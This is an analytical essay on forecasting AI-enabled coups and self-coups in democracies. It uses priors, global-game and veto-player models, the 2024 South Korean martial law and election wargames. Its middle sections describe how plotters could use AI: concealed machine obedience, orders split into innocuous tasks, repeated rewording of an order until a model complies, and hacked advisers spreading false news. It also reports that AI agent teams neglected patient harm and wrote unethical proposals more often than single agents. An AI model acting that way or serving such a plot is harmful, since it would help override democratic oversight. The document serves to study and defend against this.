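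The new record also depends on a judgement call. Polity's coders decided that the United States stopped being a democracy in 2020, and Treisman excluded this as inconsistent with their own rules. The exclusion seems reasonable, but with so few cases, adding a single event to the 1,500 country-years would double Laplace's estimate to 0.13%.

### Calling a democracy consolidated because it survived

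A democracy might last 30 years because it is secure, or because nothing has yet put it under serious strain. The political scientist Milan Svolik built a model in 2008 to separate these possibilities. It assumes that a share $\pi$ of democracies are consolidated and never revert to autocracy, while the rest face a risk each year. If that risk is a constant $h$, the share of all democracies surviving for $t$ years is

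$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)(1-h)^t$$

and the probability that a survivor is consolidated is $\pi/S(t)$. In Svolik's full model the risk can vary, and a country's characteristics affect both parts. Svolik found that economic development made consolidation more likely but had no effect on when unconsolidated democracies failed. Recessions did affect the timing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of new democracies are consolidated from the start and face no risk, while the others face a 5% risk each year. The average annual risk for a new democracy is then 2.5%. After 20 years, the chance that a surviving democracy is consolidated rises to 74%, and the average risk falls to 1.3%. After 50 years, the figures are 93% and 0.4%. The average risk fell because fragile democracies dropped out, not because any country became safer. A surviving country with an estimated risk of 0.4% may have a true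 risk of zero or 5%.

In later work, Svolik looked for an age at which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply. Treisman reports that the odds of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years, but Svolik found that this protection applied to coups and not to takeovers by incumbents. Venezuela fits that pattern, since the Lexical Index dates its breakdown to 2008, under an elected president, after 51 years of democracy. So 50 years without a breakdown should reassure a forecaster less about a president with loyal AI systems than about generals.

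A list of "30 stable democracies" can be circular in a way that is easy to miss. If an analyst draws it up today, any country that had a successful coup has probably already dropped off, so the count of zero coups is partly a result of the selection. The list should use only what people knew at the start of the period. In 1965 it might well have included Chile and Uruguay, which both lost their democracies in 1973. Models based on income and growth are less exposed to this problem because nobody has to decide which countries are consolidated. Treisman's model gives Chile a risk of about 11% in 1972, although the data used to fit it include Chile's collapse.

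### Near misses

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards stormed parliament and held its members overnight, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos ordered the army to stay loyal, and most commanders obeyed.

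A count of successful coups leaves out both attempts. Neither country was clearly a consolidated democracy at the time. France's constitution was less than three years old, and Spain had held its first free election after Franco's dictatorship only in 1977. Many people would now put both on a list of consolidated democracies, partly because the attempts failed.

France in 1958 is even harder to count. Parliament brought de Gaulle back to power while rebellious officers in Algiers threatened to intervene on the mainland. Polity records a democratic breakdown, but Treisman's classification of how democracies end omits the case because it fits none of the categories.

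Near misses are useful because they let a forecaster count real events instead of imaginary ones. Suppose the 1,500 country-years contained two failed attempts like these. The rate of attempts would be 0.13% a year. If half of such attempts succeed, as in Powell and Thyne's worldwide data, the rate of successful attempts is 0.067% a year, which happens to equal Laplace's estimate. If only one in ten succeeds in countries like these, it is 0.013%. Forecasters can use evidence to argue about that proportion, which is harder to do with a virtual coup. Adding the conspiracies in the Cline Center's data would give more cases, but less reliable ones.

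Both attempts failed in large part because soldiers refused to join, as did the 2024 attempt in South Korea. If AI could replace those soldiers, the rate of attempts would be a better starting point than the rate of successes. It would probably still be too low, because people who expect the army to refuse rarely try.

### Almost no exposure to AI-enabled seizures

The absence of AI-enabled seizures of power in 1,500 country-years of democracy does not show that the risk is below 0.2% a year. Exposure includes only the occasions on which the event could have happened, and in nearly all of those years it could not have, because plotters still needed willing people. A generous analyst might count each year since 2023 as, say, 1% of a year of exposure, because AI could already give a plotter limited help. Thirty democracies over three years would then provide 0.9 of a country-year of exposure.

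With so little exposure, the rule of three is useless. The exact bound, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, is 95% a year after one quiet country-year and 63% after three. An estimate with a prior stays almost where it started. If $p_0$ is the forecaster's initial probability and $v$ the number of virtual successes, the estimate after $n$ quiet country-years is

$$\frac{1}{1/p_0 + n/v}$$

These are the results for three forecasters who each use one virtual success:

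| Initial yearly probability | After 0 exposed country-years | After 15 | After 150 | After 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.0% | 0.63% | 0.066% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.87% | 0.40% | 0.063% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.087% | 0.040% |

After 1,500 exposed country-years, the three estimates would be within a factor of two of each other. Forecasters have roughly that much data on ordinary coups in old democracies. They have almost no data on AI-enabled seizures, so the column for zero applies, where the estimates differ by a factor of 100. The historical record can't be used to tell whether 0.1% or 10% is closer to the truth.

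This will stay true for some time after the technology arrives. If five countries automate their forces and three years pass without incident, a forecaster who began at 1% should come down only to 0.87% after those 15 exposed country-years. For anyone who started at 1% or below, the quiet years would be very weak evidence that the worry was overblown, though commentators will probably treat them as proof.

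### Choosing a prior openly

Since the prior largely determines the answer, forecasters should show how they chose it. Tom Davidson, later the lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, developed semi-informative priors for a similar problem, forecasting when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. The method ignores how close the technology seems to be and uses only a few inputs:

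- the date from which failures start to count;
- what counts as a trial;
- the probability of success on the first trial;
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less each failure lowers the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a forecaster starts at 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures. The estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

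The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson chose it by asking what several reference classes implied, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson considered all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. With each calendar year from 1956 counted as a trial, the middle value gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. After mixing in other definitions of a trial and some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson reached a central estimate of 8%, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. Those numbers look low after five more years of AI progress, which illustrates why forecasters should replace a prior like this as soon as they have more direct evidence.

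A forecaster could do the same for AI-enabled seizures, starting the count when AI can replace the people a plotter would otherwise need. Here are some candidates for the first-trial probability, per exposed country-year:

| Comparison | Yearly probability | When it would be a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups in old democracies (Jeffreys) | 0.03% | AI makes little difference |
| Attempts in old democracies, assuming two in 1,500 country-years | 0.13% | The same few people try, and now succeed |
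| Self-coups worldwide since 1950 | about 1.3% | Leaders everywhere become as tempted as the average past leader |
| Successful coups in very young countries during the Cold War | 5.3% | Taking power becomes as easy as it has ever been |

The third row divides Goldsmith's 147 self-coups by about 11,000 country-years, assuming an average of 150 countries, and the last comes from Cincotta's curve. The highest of the four rates is about 160 times the lowest. Someone who found all four equally relevant might take their geometric mean, 0.4%, which implies about a 4% chance over ten exposed years in one country. The ordinary average is 1.7%, four times as high, so the choice of average also needs to be justified. Either figure also has to be multiplied by the chance that AI ever creates the exposure. I would not put much weight on any single number here, but publishing a table like this at least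 lets critics identify which row they disagree with.

The most common objection is that the choice of trial is arbitrary. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the first $m$ trials is $m/(m+1)$. For the first ten years of AI research, that gives 91% if a trial is one year, 83% if it is two years and 99% if it is one month, even though only the definition of a trial has changed. Davidson responds by fixing the probability over a period, for example 10% in the first 20 years, and then working out the first-trial probability from it. Shorter trials then get smaller probabilities, so the length of a trial hardly matters.

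That works for the length of a trial but not for the choice of what counts as one. Davidson's central estimate of 4% by 2036 rises to 8% if a trial is an increase in the total amount of research done, and to 15% if it is an increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems, because both were growing much faster than calendar time.

The same problem would affect a forecast of AI-enabled seizures. Suppose two countries have automated forces in the first year and the number doubles every year, so that the first five years contain 62 country-years. Two forecasters agree on a 1% chance of a seizure in the first year, and both use one virtual success. The forecaster who treats each calendar year as a trial gets a chance of about 5% over the five years, while the one who treats each country-year as a trial gets about 24%. Counting country-years seems better here, since each automated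 force is a separate opportunity for a seizure. But one could also count the people with sole control of a powerful AI system, several of whom might work in the same country.

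## Modelling how many people a seizure of power needs

A starting probability taken from past coups reflects the conditions those coups depended on, including all the soldiers who stayed in their barracks. A mechanism-based model starts from the choices and constraints of the people involved, so a forecaster can replace some of those people with machines and work out what changes. A regression cannot do this because it relies on correlations in past data, and no past country-year contains such machines. However, a forecaster using a mechanism-based model has to assume how people decide whether to go along with a coup.

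### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

The best-known account of that decision, Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), treats a military coup as a coordination game, in which people mostly want to do what the others are doing. It contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more popular side wins. Officers do not want to fire on their own army, and choosing the losing side can be fatal, so most try to guess which side will win and join it. Their guesses largely determine the winner.

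A game of the type Singh uses, with two army units and invented numbers, shows how this works. Unit A prefers the government and unit B prefers the plotters. Each unit gets 2 if both back its favourite, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they back opposite sides and have to fight. If A thinks B will join the coup with probability $p$, it expects to get $p$ from joining and $2(1-p)$ from staying loyal. A therefore joins if $p$ is above two thirds, even though it prefers the government. There are two stable outcomes, one where both units stay loyal and one where both join.

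This explains why plotters rush to capture radio stations and announce that the government has already fallen, and why coups are rarely bloody. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotter calls the senior commanders together, tells them they have all agreed to a coup, and waits. Anyone who wants to object sees that nobody else is objecting.

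Singh's book draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. In that dataset, success was strongly correlated with the military's ability to coordinate. The book also follows ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, grouped by whether they began among top officers, in the middle ranks or among ordinary soldiers. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain with most other theories, because it failed even though the senior commanders supported it.

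The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, finds the argument compelling but thinks Singh puts too much weight on control of information. In 2016 Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, but their coup still failed. Singh responds to cases like this by arguing that what plotters broadcast matters as well as whether they can broadcast. Hugo Chávez's attempted coup in Venezuela had wide support but failed, on Singh's account, because the plotters garbled their announcement. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since one can nearly always find fault with a failed coup's message.

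Rabinowitz also points to a Ghanaian attempt in 1967, which Singh says nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what officers heard. It failed when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination. Soldiers may also believe a plotter's message only because they already regard the government as illegitimate. Mitchell Sutton, reviewing the book for *Australian Outlook*, was more impressed by its statistics and fieldwork, but neither shows how much of soldiers' behaviour comes from expectations and how much from prior loyalty. A forecasting model should therefore allow for both.

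### A threshold for success

The two-unit game has two stable outcomes and gives no way to choose between them. Economists get around this with a global game, in which everyone is slightly unsure of the facts. The version here is about as simple as such a game can be. (Its letters have nothing to do with those in the earlier regression.)

Let $s$ be the regime's strength, meaning the share of the armed forces that must join a coup for it to succeed. A soldier who joins loses $c$ whatever happens and gains 1 if the coup succeeds. A soldier who stays out gets 0, so joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above $c$. Each soldier has a private, almost exact estimate of $s$.

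A soldier who is sure that $s$ is below 0 will join, because the regime is about to fall without any push. A soldier whose impression is just above 0 knows that some others have probably formed impressions below 0 and will join, which makes joining attractive to him too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher impressions, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning runs downwards from $s$ above 1, where no coup can succeed and nobody joins. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and only soldiers with impressions below it join.

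To find the cutoff, take a soldier who is exactly on it. The people who join are those with lower impressions, but this soldier has no idea whether their own impression is among the lowest in the army or among the highest. Every share of joiners from 0 to 1 is therefore equally likely from where this soldier stands, and the chance that the share reaches $s$ is $1-s$. The soldier is undecided when that chance equals the cost:

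$$1 - s^* = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^* = 1-c$$

Since the impressions are almost exact, nearly everyone ends up on the same side of the cutoff. The coup succeeds if the share of the forces it needs, $s$, is at most $1-c$, and fails otherwise. With $c=0.7$, only a coup that needs 30% of the forces or less will succeed. One that needs 40% fails because soldiers fear that others will hold back, even though each would be better off by 0.3 if they all joined.

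*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) derives an equivalent threshold and fits the game to coup data. Its threshold is the gain from a successful coup divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a failed one. Here the gain is $1-c$ and the loss is $c$, so the threshold is again $1-c$.

### Adding machines to the army

Suppose a share $a$ of the forces consists of machines that always obey the plotter. If a share $j$ of the remaining soldiers join, the coup succeeds when $a+(1-a)j$ is at least $s$. The soldier on the cutoff still regards every value of $j$ as equally likely, so the chance of success is $(1-s)/(1-a)$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives

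$$s^* = a + (1-a)(1-c)$$

If instead a share $b$ never joins, the coup needs $(1-b)j$ to reach $s$, and the threshold becomes

$$s^* = (1-b)(1-c)$$

An army could also contain both kinds of machine, in which case $s^* = a + (1-a-b)(1-c)$. These are the thresholds for three values of $c$:

| Composition of the forces | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
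| Half obey the plotter | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Half never join | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A quarter obey, a quarter never join | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Whether AI makes a coup easier or harder therefore depends on whom the systems obey. With $c=0.7$, the same amount of automation can more than double the threshold or halve it.

The two effects differ in size. Obedient machines raise the threshold by $ac$, and machines that never join lower it by $b(1-c)$. In a consolidated democracy, anyone who helps a plotter can expect a long prison sentence, so $c$ is presumably high. Most of the soldiers replaced by machines would then have refused to take part, so machines that also refuse add little protection, while obedient machines remove a lot. At $c=0.9$, it takes nine machines that never join to offset one that obeys the plotter.

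Obedient machines also make the other soldiers much more willing to join the coup, if those soldiers know the machines are on the plotter's side. When machines make up half the army, they can overcome a regime strength of up to 0.50 alone, but the threshold in the middle column is 0.65 because other soldiers join them. If the machines' loyalty is secret, soldiers behave as if $a$ were zero, and the coup succeeds only when $s$ is at most 0.50. A plotter would therefore want to hide the loyalty until the day of the coup and then announce it.

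Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study a related case in which some citizens always attack the regime, and neither the government nor the opposition leader knows in advance how many there are. Governments with automated forces could face the same uncertainty if nobody had audited the machines properly.

Machines that never join a coup may not defend the government either. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that a plotter might need only 10% of the forces if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, the formula gives a threshold of 0.10. This can make the case look safer than it is, because the formula treats $s$ as fixed, while a regime is much weaker if its machines stand idle than if they fight back. If idle machines brought $s$ down to 0.05, the plotter's 10% would be twice what was needed.

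An instruction to do nothing if the law is unclear is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An instruction to protect the legislature would keep $s$ higher, but someone would have to decide in advance how a machine should recognise the lawful government, and a plotter would want to influence that decision.

### When soldiers know less

Soldiers in a real coup have inexact information, and Baker and colleagues estimated how inexact it is using the Cline Center's data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They had no data on how many people took part in each coup, so they treated coups coded as popular as strong attacks and those coded as conspiratorial as weak ones. Of the 82 strong attacks, 71 succeeded, compared with 305 of the 559 intermediate ones and none of the 198 weak ones. The last figure is probably less informative than it looks. The Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for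 plots that the authorities stopped before anyone carried them out, so if those plots are the weak attacks, they failed by definition.

The model estimates the noise from mismatches, such as the 11 strong attacks that failed. In the simplest version, the errors in people's impressions were about as large as the spread in regime strength across cases. When Baker and colleagues added country characteristics, the errors were typically about 1.75 times as large. These numbers depend on which attacks are classified as strong or weak, but the errors are clearly not close to zero.

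With that much noise, soldiers rely heavily on what everyone believed beforehand, and the threshold moves with those beliefs. Solving Baker and colleagues' equation for $c=0.7$, with errors as large as the spread in regime strength, gives:

| Regime strength that everyone expected | Threshold for success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.04 |

A plotter who could lower the expectation from 1 to 0 would raise the threshold about eightfold without recruiting anyone. The plotters Singh describes hope to do roughly this with a radio station. Davidson and colleagues imagine a hacked AI adviser that tells most of the military at once that the coup has succeeded. Such an adviser could be far more effective than a radio station, so AI might help plotters well before it can replace soldiers.

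Baker and colleagues' model also separates how attractive a coup is from how feasible it is, which is close to the earlier distinction between motive and opportunity. In the model, income, growth and democracy affect coups mainly by changing how attractive they are. However, the model separates the two by assuming that people attempt a coup whenever it would benefit them, regardless of the odds. When Baker and colleagues simulated weaker regimes, successful coups rose from 173 to about 200, but attempts stayed at 398. Real plotters surely consider their chances, so the model would understate the danger if AI made success more likely. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory experiments have found only limited support for global games as a description of how people behave.

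### People who can each stop the plot

A global game describes a large body of soldiers, none of whom matters individually. But a seizure of power also depends on particular people, such as the officer who controls the armoury or the official who has to sign the decree. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. He uses the number of veto players to explain why some governments find it so hard to change policy, and the same idea applies to a plot.

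If each of $n$ veto players refuses with probability $r$, independently of the others, the plot gets past all of them with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

With $r=0.1$, a plot that needs 20 people succeeds 12% of the time. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the plot needs only five people and succeeds 59% of the time. The size of this effect depends heavily on $r$:

| Chance that each person refuses | Success with 20 people | Success with 5 people | Increase |
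|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 12% | 59% | 4.9 times |
| 30% | 0.08% | 17% | 210 times |

Countries where officials refuse readily are the safest to begin with, and they also have the most to lose from automation.

The formula assumes that a refusal is final, but often it is not. In the Saturday Night Massacre, officials resigned rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and the next official in line dismissed him. Suppose a plotter can make one replacement for each person who refuses, and the replacement is equally likely to refuse. At $r=0.1$, only 1% of the posts then stay blocked, and a plot that needs 20 people succeeds 82% of the time instead of 12%. But replacing people takes time, and plotters usually have little of it.

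Of the model's assumptions, AI undermines independence the most. If 20 officials are copies of the same AI model, they will tend to respond to an order in the same way. If they always agree, they amount to a single veto player, and a plot that would get past 20 people 12% of the time gets past the copies 90% of the time. An office with five people and 15 identical copies has only about six independent checks, so the plot has a 53% chance of getting past it.

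Identical copies would not be a problem if the model were reliable enough. A model that refused unlawful orders 88% of the time would protect a government as well as those 20 people, and one that refused 99% of the time would protect it far better. But a plotter with private access to the model can test different wordings of the order in advance until a copy accepts one. A general who sounded out officers this way would probably be arrested.

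Davidson suggests having two companies develop military AI separately, so that one company's system controls a robot and the other's can shut it down. If each system refuses an unlawful order 90% of the time and their failures are independent, a plotter gets past both 1% of the time. If the two systems are copies of one model and fail on the same orders, the plotter succeeds 10% of the time. Companies that train on similar data with similar methods will probably produce systems that share some weaknesses, so the real figure would lie between 1% and 10%.

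### Whether AI systems would act as checks

Nobody has measured how often AI systems would refuse to help with a coup, but there is some evidence on whether they look out for harm when they work in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

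In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of \$1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the results show which goal the agents gave up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two models.

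More capable models do not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A government could not test one AI agent and assume that a ministry staffed by many of them would behave the same way.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, but they explained the results of the news task much less clearly.

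This matters because a sensible plotter would ask one agent to reschedule the guards, another to suspend some user accounts and a third to reroute a convoy, rather than order an AI system to overthrow the government. An agent that checks only its own work will see nothing wrong, so it is not really a veto player. In the formula, $r$ would fall as the plotter divided the work more finely. If $r$ dropped from 10% to 2%, a plot that needed 20 agents would succeed 67% of the time, even if the agents' failures were independent.

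The experiments do not closely resemble a coup. They tested trade-offs between two legitimate goals, and no agent received an order to break the law on someone's behalf. A model that treats missed sepsis cases as another agent's job might still refuse to help arrest legislators. In the closest test, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate opinion before an election. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did. There was some gap with Opus 4.7 and less of one with the other models.

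Human officials also leave problems to one another, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on human bystanders. AI teams may be easier to fix. Most teams came close to the single agent's results when they had a written safety specification and one agent was in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change the others' work. Peer review and group chats did not reliably achieve this. But somebody has to set up the team this way, and in a self-coup that person may work for the plotter.

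### South Korea's night of martial law

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. The South Korean constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it, which meant 151 of the 300. Yoon therefore had to stop the legislators from meeting, and had perhaps two hours to do it. Courts and investigators have since reconstructed the night in enough detail to show which refusals made a difference.

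Special forces were supposed to reach the Assembly by helicopter, through restricted airspace over Seoul. An operations officer at the Capital Defence Command had to approve the flights, but nobody had explained their purpose, and the officer withheld approval for about 40 minutes. The helicopters landed shortly before midnight. By then many legislators had got into the building, some by climbing over the fence because police had closed the gates. Their staff piled furniture against the doors.

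Soldiers broke in through the windows at about half past midnight. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon telephoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. Yoon denied this. Kwak did not have the troops carry out the order. Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defence Command, gave a similar order to a colonel, Cho Sung-hyun. Cho testified that he asked Lee to reconsider. He also told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. At about one o'clock, the 190 legislators present voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to end it at around 4:30 a.m.

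Others held back too. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, declined to help track down politicians on an arrest list. Some of the soldiers sent to seize the election commission's computers delayed their arrival.

The 40-minute delay probably mattered most. Soldiers who landed soon after eleven would have found far fewer legislators inside, perhaps too few to vote. Kwak's decision was the next most important, because the troops were already in the building and the vote was only half an hour away. The effect of Cho's reinforcements is harder to judge, since they would have had to get through a large crowd. Hong's refusal did not stop others from setting out to make the arrests, and the slow progress at the election commission had no effect on the vote.

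This fits the veto-player model only in part. No single person stopped the plot, and the officer who did most to slow it down was not defying the president but waiting for a proper explanation. What the refusals had in common was that they used up time. For a plot with a deadline, it may be better to add up the delays than to count the refusals. If person $i$ delays the plot by $d_i$ minutes and the plotters have $T$ minutes, the plot succeeds when

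$$\sum_i d_i < T$$

In this version, a person who hesitates for half an hour can matter as much as someone who refuses outright but is easy to replace.

The delays also show a problem that AI could solve for a plotter. Yoon told very few people in advance, which kept the plan from leaking but left most of those who had to carry it out confused and unprepared. An automated force could start at full speed without the plotter telling anyone in advance.

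Events a month later fit Singh's account better. On 3 January 2025, about 200 presidential guards and soldiers blocked investigators who had come to arrest Yoon. When the investigators returned on 15 January with a much larger police force, resistance looked hopeless and most of the guards stood aside, although the president and most of the guards were the same as before.

The case also gives a very rough value for $r$. Suppose about 15 people, which is a guess, were in a position to stop or seriously delay the plan. Four of them did: the airspace officer, Kwak, Cho and Hong. That puts $r$ at about 27%, well above the 10% used earlier. However, the senior police commanders mostly complied, and several of the officers who described their own reluctance did so while facing prosecution. South Koreans had also lived under military rule until the 1980s, so officers in other democracies might refuse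 less readily.

Automation might not have helped Yoon at every step. A computer in charge of the airspace might have cleared the helicopters at once on a commander's authority, or it might have rejected them all night for lack of a flight plan. Robots in place of the special forces would have been more dangerous if they took orders directly from the president, because Kwak could not then have left an order unexecuted.

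### From thresholds to probabilities

A critic could fairly say that these models do not forecast anything. They show that obedient machines make a coup easier and that identical copies make poor checks, but their numerical results depend on their inputs. Nobody has measured $s$ for any country, and without that measurement a threshold of 0.65 cannot be converted into a probability.

The critic is right, and the gap is large. If $s$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.65 raises the chance of success from 30% to 65%. But if the range in a strong democracy is 0.7 to 1.1, a coup fails at either threshold. With $c=0.7$, obedient machines then make no difference until they reach 57% of the forces. At 80%, the threshold is 0.86 and the chance of success has risen from zero to 40%. In such a country, the early years of automation would give no sign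 that the risk would later rise.

What the models do offer is a list of things to find out, and much of it is more accessible than the probability of a coup:

- the share of the forces near the capital that would carry out one person's order with no other human involved;
- what the remaining systems would do in a constitutional crisis, and in particular whether they would defend anything;
- how many separately developed AI models the government relies on;
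- how often those models refuse an unlawful order when someone splits it into harmless-looking pieces;
- how long it takes to replace an official who refuses.

Researchers could answer the first three questions from procurement records and inspections, at least for governments that allow them. AI companies could answer the fourth now, with experiments similar to those of Srinivasan and colleagues. Researchers can also use agent-based simulations, in which many simulated soldiers and officials react to one another, to explore how the answers combine, but these simulations need the same four answers as inputs.

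None of these measurements would show how many people want to seize power, so a forecaster still has to use the historical record for that. In the earlier example, two failed attempts in 1,500 country-years gave a rate of 0.13% a year. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the yearly risk of a successful seizure is about 0.016%. If it needs five, the risk is about 0.08%. Both figures assume the same rate of attempts, although more people would probably try if a plot needed fewer accomplices.

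## Running wargames and simulations

A formula for a plot with 20 veto players leaves out most of what those people might do, such as stalling, bargaining, leaking the plan, or doing something the modeler didn't anticipate. Wargames and simulations let a forecaster see how such reactions build on one another.

In a wargame, people play roles such as president or general and choose what to do each turn, and a referee decides what happens. In an agent-based simulation, a computer simulates many people who follow simple rules. Researchers have also begun to use language models as players. These methods can suggest how a seizure of power might unfold and what might stop it, but they can't give its probability.

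### Games about contested American elections

The Transition Integrity Project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes four games that 67 people played in June 2020, five months before the US presidential election. Each game had seven teams of two or three people: the two campaigns, elected officials from each party, federal employees and appointees, the media, and the public. Most players had experience in the kind of role they played. A team could attempt anything. The other teams argued about whether it would work, and referees decided with the help of dice.

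The organisers chose a different election result to start each game:

| Starting result | How the game ended |
|---|---|
| Unclear for weeks | Both sides claimed the presidency on inauguration day |
| Clear Biden win | Trump disputed the result, then turned to pardons and business deals |
| Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote | Biden withdrew his concession, and both sides claimed the presidency |
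| Narrow Biden win | Four Republican senators recognised Biden, and the Secret Service escorted Trump out |

Some moves resembled what happened that winter. In the first game, Republican officials claimed that Vice President Mike Pence could accept or reject electoral votes as he wished, and Trump's lawyers later made much the same argument to Pence. In two games, state legislatures sent rival sets of electors to Washington. In reality, no legislature did this, but Republican activists in seven states signed their own electoral certificates.

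The news story *Trump allies at Heritage declare 2024 election illegitimate in advance* notes that the players raised concerns about violence in their report but did not foresee the deadly riot at the Capitol that interrupted the certification.

The games also contained too few refusals. Teams playing Republican officials and political appointees usually went along with Trump's team. In the real transition, Pence refused to reject electoral votes, Georgia's Republican secretary of state refused to "find" votes for Trump, and senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign. The team structure may partly explain the difference. When two or three people play every elected Republican in the country, they will usually settle on one decision, so the game has one potential veto player instead of hundreds. A game about AI-enabled seizures would need to avoid this, because AI might change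 how many people can refuse.

In 2024 some of the same organisers ran the Democracy Futures Project, hosted by the Brennan Center for Justice. Its five exercises, two on Zoom and three in person, assumed that an authoritarian candidate had already won the presidency. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes the Brennan Center's description, which says 175 participants played out the president's early actions, based by the organisers on Trump's public statements. One organiser's account in The Bulwark lists former senior officials from Trump's first administration among the players. In *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, published in The New Republic, a participant concluded that opponents had no effective Plan B.

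*America's Dark Future* (Galen, 2024) gives another player's account. Galen reposted it a month into Trump's second term, noting that too much of it was coming true. This is weak evidence that the exercises could forecast anything, because the organisers had taken the president's moves from Trump's own promises. A match mostly shows that Trump meant them. A better test would compare how courts, governors and generals responded in the games with how they have responded since.

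The choice of subject looks sound. In February 2025, US Northern Command held a classified wargame on using troops for domestic law enforcement, according to records that the Cato Institute obtained through a lawsuit. One option was a "limited suspension" of the Posse Comitatus Act, which normally forbids using troops this way.

### How designers' politics show

Conservative groups ran games on similar questions. The Claremont Institute's *79 Days Report* (2020) simulated an ambiguous result that led to court fights lasting until Congress met on 6 January. Four years later the Heritage Foundation led a project that reused the Transition Integrity Project's name and brought together 50 experts for two exercises over ten days. *Anticipating Election Disruptions to Ensure a Safe Transition of Presidential Power* (Ellwanger, Howell and DeVore, 2024) describes the project. In *Analysis Examines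 What Happens If Biden Clings to Power*, the journalist Fred Lucas (2024) quotes the report's finding that Biden was "very well-positioned to hold the White House by force". Biden dropped out of the race ten days after the report came out and handed over power on schedule the following January.

Designers on each side thus treated the other side's president as the danger, but they largely agreed about how the danger would arise. The American Interest's *Getting from November to January* (2020), an account of the first project, describes the large structural advantage of an incumbent who ignores norms. The Federalist's *In 2020 the Left Predicted Trump Would Cling to Office* (2024) reports the Heritage project's main finding, that the greatest threat to a peaceful transition always comes from the incumbent. Because political opponents reached this conclusion separately, it is less likely to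 come from their politics. It might still come from the format they shared, since both projects set out to study disputed elections and were unlikely to find that the danger lay elsewhere.

### Why the share of runs is not a probability

Two of the four games in 2020 ended with two people claiming to be president, but that does not mean this outcome had a 50% chance of happening. Even if the games had been a random sample of possible futures, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 7% to 93% with only four games. More games would narrow the interval, but because they would not be a random sample, it would probably center on the wrong number.

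Let $w_k$ be the share of runs that start from scenario $k$, and $q_k$ the share of those runs that end in a takeover. The overall share of runs with a takeover is then

$$\sum_k w_k q_k$$

The designers choose each scenario's weight, $w_k$, and their rules and players largely determine $q_k$, how often it ends in a takeover. A forecast needs the real chance of each scenario, which takes separate work to estimate, and the real chance of a takeover within it. Suppose the two starting results that led to rival presidents in the games had a combined real-world chance of 10%, only one in five such elections would have produced rival presidents, and no other result would have. The real probability of rival presidents would then be 2%, compared with 50% in the games.

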